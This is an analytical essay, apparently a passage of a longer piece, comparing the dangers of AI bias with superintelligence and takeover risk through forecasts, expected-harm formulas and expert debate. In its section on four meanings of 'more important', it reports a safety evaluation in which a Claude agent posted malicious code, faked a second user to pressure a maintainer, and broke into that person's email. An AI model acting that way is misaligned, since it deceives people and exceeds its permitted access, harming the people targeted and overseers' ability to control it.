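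The third premise does not apply to autonomous weapons. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. To say which danger is greater, someone would have to compare the harm each has done to people, but Knight gave no evidence about weapons. The two dangers also overlap, because a weapon that recognises people could misidentify one group more often than another, as some face recognition software does.

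### How close superintelligence looks in December 2026

In 2017 Giannandrea saw "no technological basis" for thinking superintelligence imminent. That claim is much harder to make now. One measure of progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software, compared with about one hour for the best models in March 2025 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in another 22 months. Nobody knows whether the pace will hold, and a machine that could do a year of a programmer's work would not necessarily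 be superintelligent.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as one person against the US military.

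A week later Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at closer to 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board. These figures are one expert's judgment, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

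Several researchers have questioned the measurements behind such forecasts. METR (2026) itself warned in January that its time horizons are imprecise and do not measure how long a model can work alone. It estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time matters more for forecasting, because even if every horizon were 2.3 times shorter, a given milestone would arrive only about four months later.

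Fithian (2026) analysed 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it matters less for current models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes.

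A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal OpenAI and Google data on research tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If the internal horizons were growing as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that between June and October OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than forecast, so the delay could be far longer.

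Models also remain weak at some tasks that depend on judgment. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and a computer can't check the choice of a research direction in the same way.

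Gebru and Bender (2026) dismissed that summer's announcements as hype in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is superintelligence approaching?"), an essay in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition. They argued that the celebrated hacking incidents resulted from poor security and that the mathematical results were less novel than they looked. The point about mathematics is out of date. By November, Christiano could cite hundreds of results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

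Giannandrea's claim was reasonable in 2017. Richard Socher repeated much of the argument for the World Economic Forum in *AI isn't dangerous, but human bias is* (Socher, 2019). By December 2026, there are technological reasons to think that superintelligence may be near, and informed people disagree about whether it is one year away or many. The forum's page now lists Socher as the founder of a company called Recursive Superintelligence.

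### Four meanings of "more important"

Bias is the more certain danger. Court records, hospital data and wrongful arrests provide evidence of it, while no AI system has taken over anything. But the evidence that people could lose control of AI is no longer purely theoretical. According to Field, Christiano described a safety evaluation earlier in 2026 in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task. The agent then invented a second user to pressure the code's maintainer, and broke into the maintainer's email. This incident was minor compared with six months in jail for a crime somebody else committed, but it is evidence that a model may deceive people who get in its way.

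Bias has done more harm so far than superintelligence, which does not exist. Any danger that has not yet happened ranks lower by this measure. In December 2019, seasonal flu had killed far more people than Covid-19, and a health ministry that planned only from past deaths would have prepared for the wrong disease. Comparing the harm from bias with the harm from autonomous weapons would require a count of the victims of each, and neither count exists.

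How neglected each danger is depends on how much effort goes into it relative to its size. Knight's claim that almost no one was trying to correct bias is no longer true of research, which has produced hundreds of tests and several repairs. It is closer to true of enforcement, because independent audits of government systems are rare and US agencies have stopped pursuing disparate impact. But the harm bias does doesn't show how many people are working on the control of advanced AI, or whether they are enough.

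In the most practical sense, the "greater danger" is the one that most deserves additional effort, such as another year of a researcher's time. Even a large and certain harm may not deserve it, because the harm may be hard to reduce or so many people may already be working on it that one more would add little. The harm bias already causes therefore supports the article's ranking in the first two senses at most.

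### The break-even probability

One way to compare the two dangers is by expected harm, meaning the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Let *B* be the harm that bias will do over some period, *C* the harm that a catastrophe would do, and *p* the probability of a catastrophe in that period. The catastrophe has the greater expected harm if *pC* is larger than *B*, so the break-even probability is

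*p\** = *B*/*C*

Much of the dispute between the two camps is about *p*. Nobody has a credible total for either harm, but for a given *p* the formula still shows how bad a takeover would have to be to outweigh bias. If *p* is 10% for the next year, as Christiano thinks, bias is the greater expected harm only if a takeover would be less than ten times as bad as a year of biased decisions. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, so few people who accept the 10% could accept the article's ranking on this measure. If *p* is one in 10,000, bias is the greater expected harm as long as a takeover would be less than 10,000 times as bad. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible, so that *p* is zero, should rank bias first however bad a takeover would be.

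Deciding where to put the next unit of effort requires a different formula. Suppose that one unit spent on bias prevents an amount of harm *b*, and that the same unit spent on controlling AI lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δ*p*. The second use does more good if

Δ*p* > *b*/*C*

Even if catastrophe is likely, Δ*p* is close to zero if nobody knows how to lower the risk, and the effort is then better spent on bias. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises his guest as thinking that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. That could mean more research is badly needed or that it would achieve little. By contrast, some repairs of biased models have been quick and measurable, as with the hospital score.

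There are good reasons not to rely on this arithmetic alone.

- If *C* is large enough, even a minuscule *p* outweighs every present harm. A person could then justify ignoring any victim by describing a sufficiently terrible future, without evidence that it is likely.
- The value of *C* depends on moral questions, such as whether to count people who would never be born after an extinction. Two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about *C* by a factor of a billion.
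- Adding up harms ignores who suffers them and whether anyone wronged them. A man whom police jail on a false match has a claim against those police, and a lower risk of catastrophe for everybody else does not compensate him.
- The formulas assume that effort goes to one danger or the other. Better access for outside auditors could reduce both.

The third objection supports some of the article's urgency but not its ranking of the dangers. A city has a duty to stop discriminating however likely an AI takeover is, just as it must stop poisoning a river even if an earthquake would do more damage. But that duty belongs to the city, and a foundation or a young researcher can't use it to decide which problem to work on.

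The article's ranking was therefore defensible on the evidence in 2017, when few cases supported its warning about bias but there was even less evidence that superintelligence was imminent. Its most important phrase was "at least for now." By December 2026 the evidence of bias is much stronger, but the premise that superintelligence is not imminent is in serious dispute. The ranking now needs an argument that the risk of takeover is very small or that no one can reduce it.

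### Those who put present harms first

Joy Buolamwini, who led the *Gender Shades* test, argued in 2023 that existing AI systems with demonstrated harms are more dangerous than hypothetical superintelligent ones because they are real. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill without being intelligent. Buolamwini does not oppose efforts to prevent deadly AI and supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but objects to treating hypothetical harms as more important because that diverts money and lawmakers' attention from people AI is already hurting. A real danger is more certain than a hypothetical one, but not necessarily greater. If the focus on hypothetical harms did divert money and attention, that would be a practical reason to rank existing harms first.

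Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* about the risks of large language models. In March 2023 they replied to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that the harms of AI come from what people and companies do, and listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds distracts from these harms and from the companies responsible.

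Gebru still held this view in October 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru called claims of a threat to humanity's existence overblown and said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. By this account, company leaders market their products as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves, so that nobody discusses faulty systems or holds the companies liable under existing laws. Someone could accept the charge about lobbying and still think the danger is real, since the companies' motives don't determine whether it exists.

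### Those who put extinction on the agenda

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement does not rank extinction above bias. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that it would be reckless to ignore present harms and also reckless to attend only to them.

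Some signatories do rank the two dangers. Earlier that month, Hinton told CNN that the concerns Gebru and others had raised were not as "existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. This is hard to dispute if "serious" refers to the worst possible outcome, but it doesn't show that a takeover is more likely or that more people should work on preventing it. Knight's comparison, which ranks bias as the greater danger, has the same gap.

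### Those who reject the choice

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in a 2020 paper, *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, that dividing AI research into near-term and long-term camps confuses four separate questions: how advanced the AI system is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they would be. The answers need not go together, though people assume that bias is near, certain and moderate while superintelligence is distant, speculative and extreme. A biased welfare model is simple technology, but its effects on a family's debts and schooling could last for decades. Christiano's forecast combines the most advanced systems with a period of one to three years. Knight's article treats "not imminent" as though it also answered the questions about certainty and scale.

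The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and the loss of trust in institutions, until a society is too weak to survive a shock it would once have absorbed. If the risk is accumulative, discrimination by AI is part of the danger, so work against bias would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

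If Kasirzadeh is right, *B* and *C* are not separate quantities, and dividing one by the other makes little sense. But the accumulative route requires harms to pile up faster than institutions correct them, and the record on that is mixed. Detroit changed its rules after wrongful arrests, and the Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal. In the UK, however, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the face recognition threshold because of bias, then reversed the decision a month later.

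### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out bias?

The worry that Buolamwini expressed dates back to at least 2018, when a commentary in Fortune complained that stories about killer machines "distract us from addressing the immediate threats posed by AI", and named biased training data as one of those threats.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about the harms AI already causes. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. Participants read randomly assigned news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms to society, or its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about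 different risks.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. In every group, people worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. Hoes, quoted by the University of Zurich, concludes that debate about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as an example of a general rule and suggests assuming that claims that one worry distracts from another are false.

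The experiments are good evidence only against a simple version of the claim, in which fear of a takeover pushes concern about bias out of people's minds. They tested brief exposure to headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, survey participants can worry about both problems at once, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose where to send them, and a parliament that spends a day on superintelligence cannot spend that day on hiring software. Ministers and donors could shift their attention away from bias even if public opinion did not change.

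Laws and executive orders offer some evidence, most of which does not suggest that concern about extinction has crowded out concern about bias. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and told agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act also addresses both concerns, with duties for hiring and welfare systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models. In these cases, measures on the two concerns were adopted or revoked together. The US retreat from disparate-impact enforcement also has a different cause, since the administration objects to that kind of liability whether or not AI is involved.

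When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. The institute therefore dropped the subject in favour of what the government called the most serious risks. The examples the government gave were mainly weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, so fear of an AI takeover may have had little to do with the decision.

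There is less evidence about funding. In November 2023, ten US foundations announced more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, including the protection of rights. Funding for present harms evidently continued after the extinction statement, but the announcement doesn't show how much the foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same funders and legislators over time and see whether money and hearings for one problem fell when interest in the other rose. Testing Gebru's charge of regulatory capture would require finding out what AI companies privately asked lawmakers for while they were warning the public about superintelligence.
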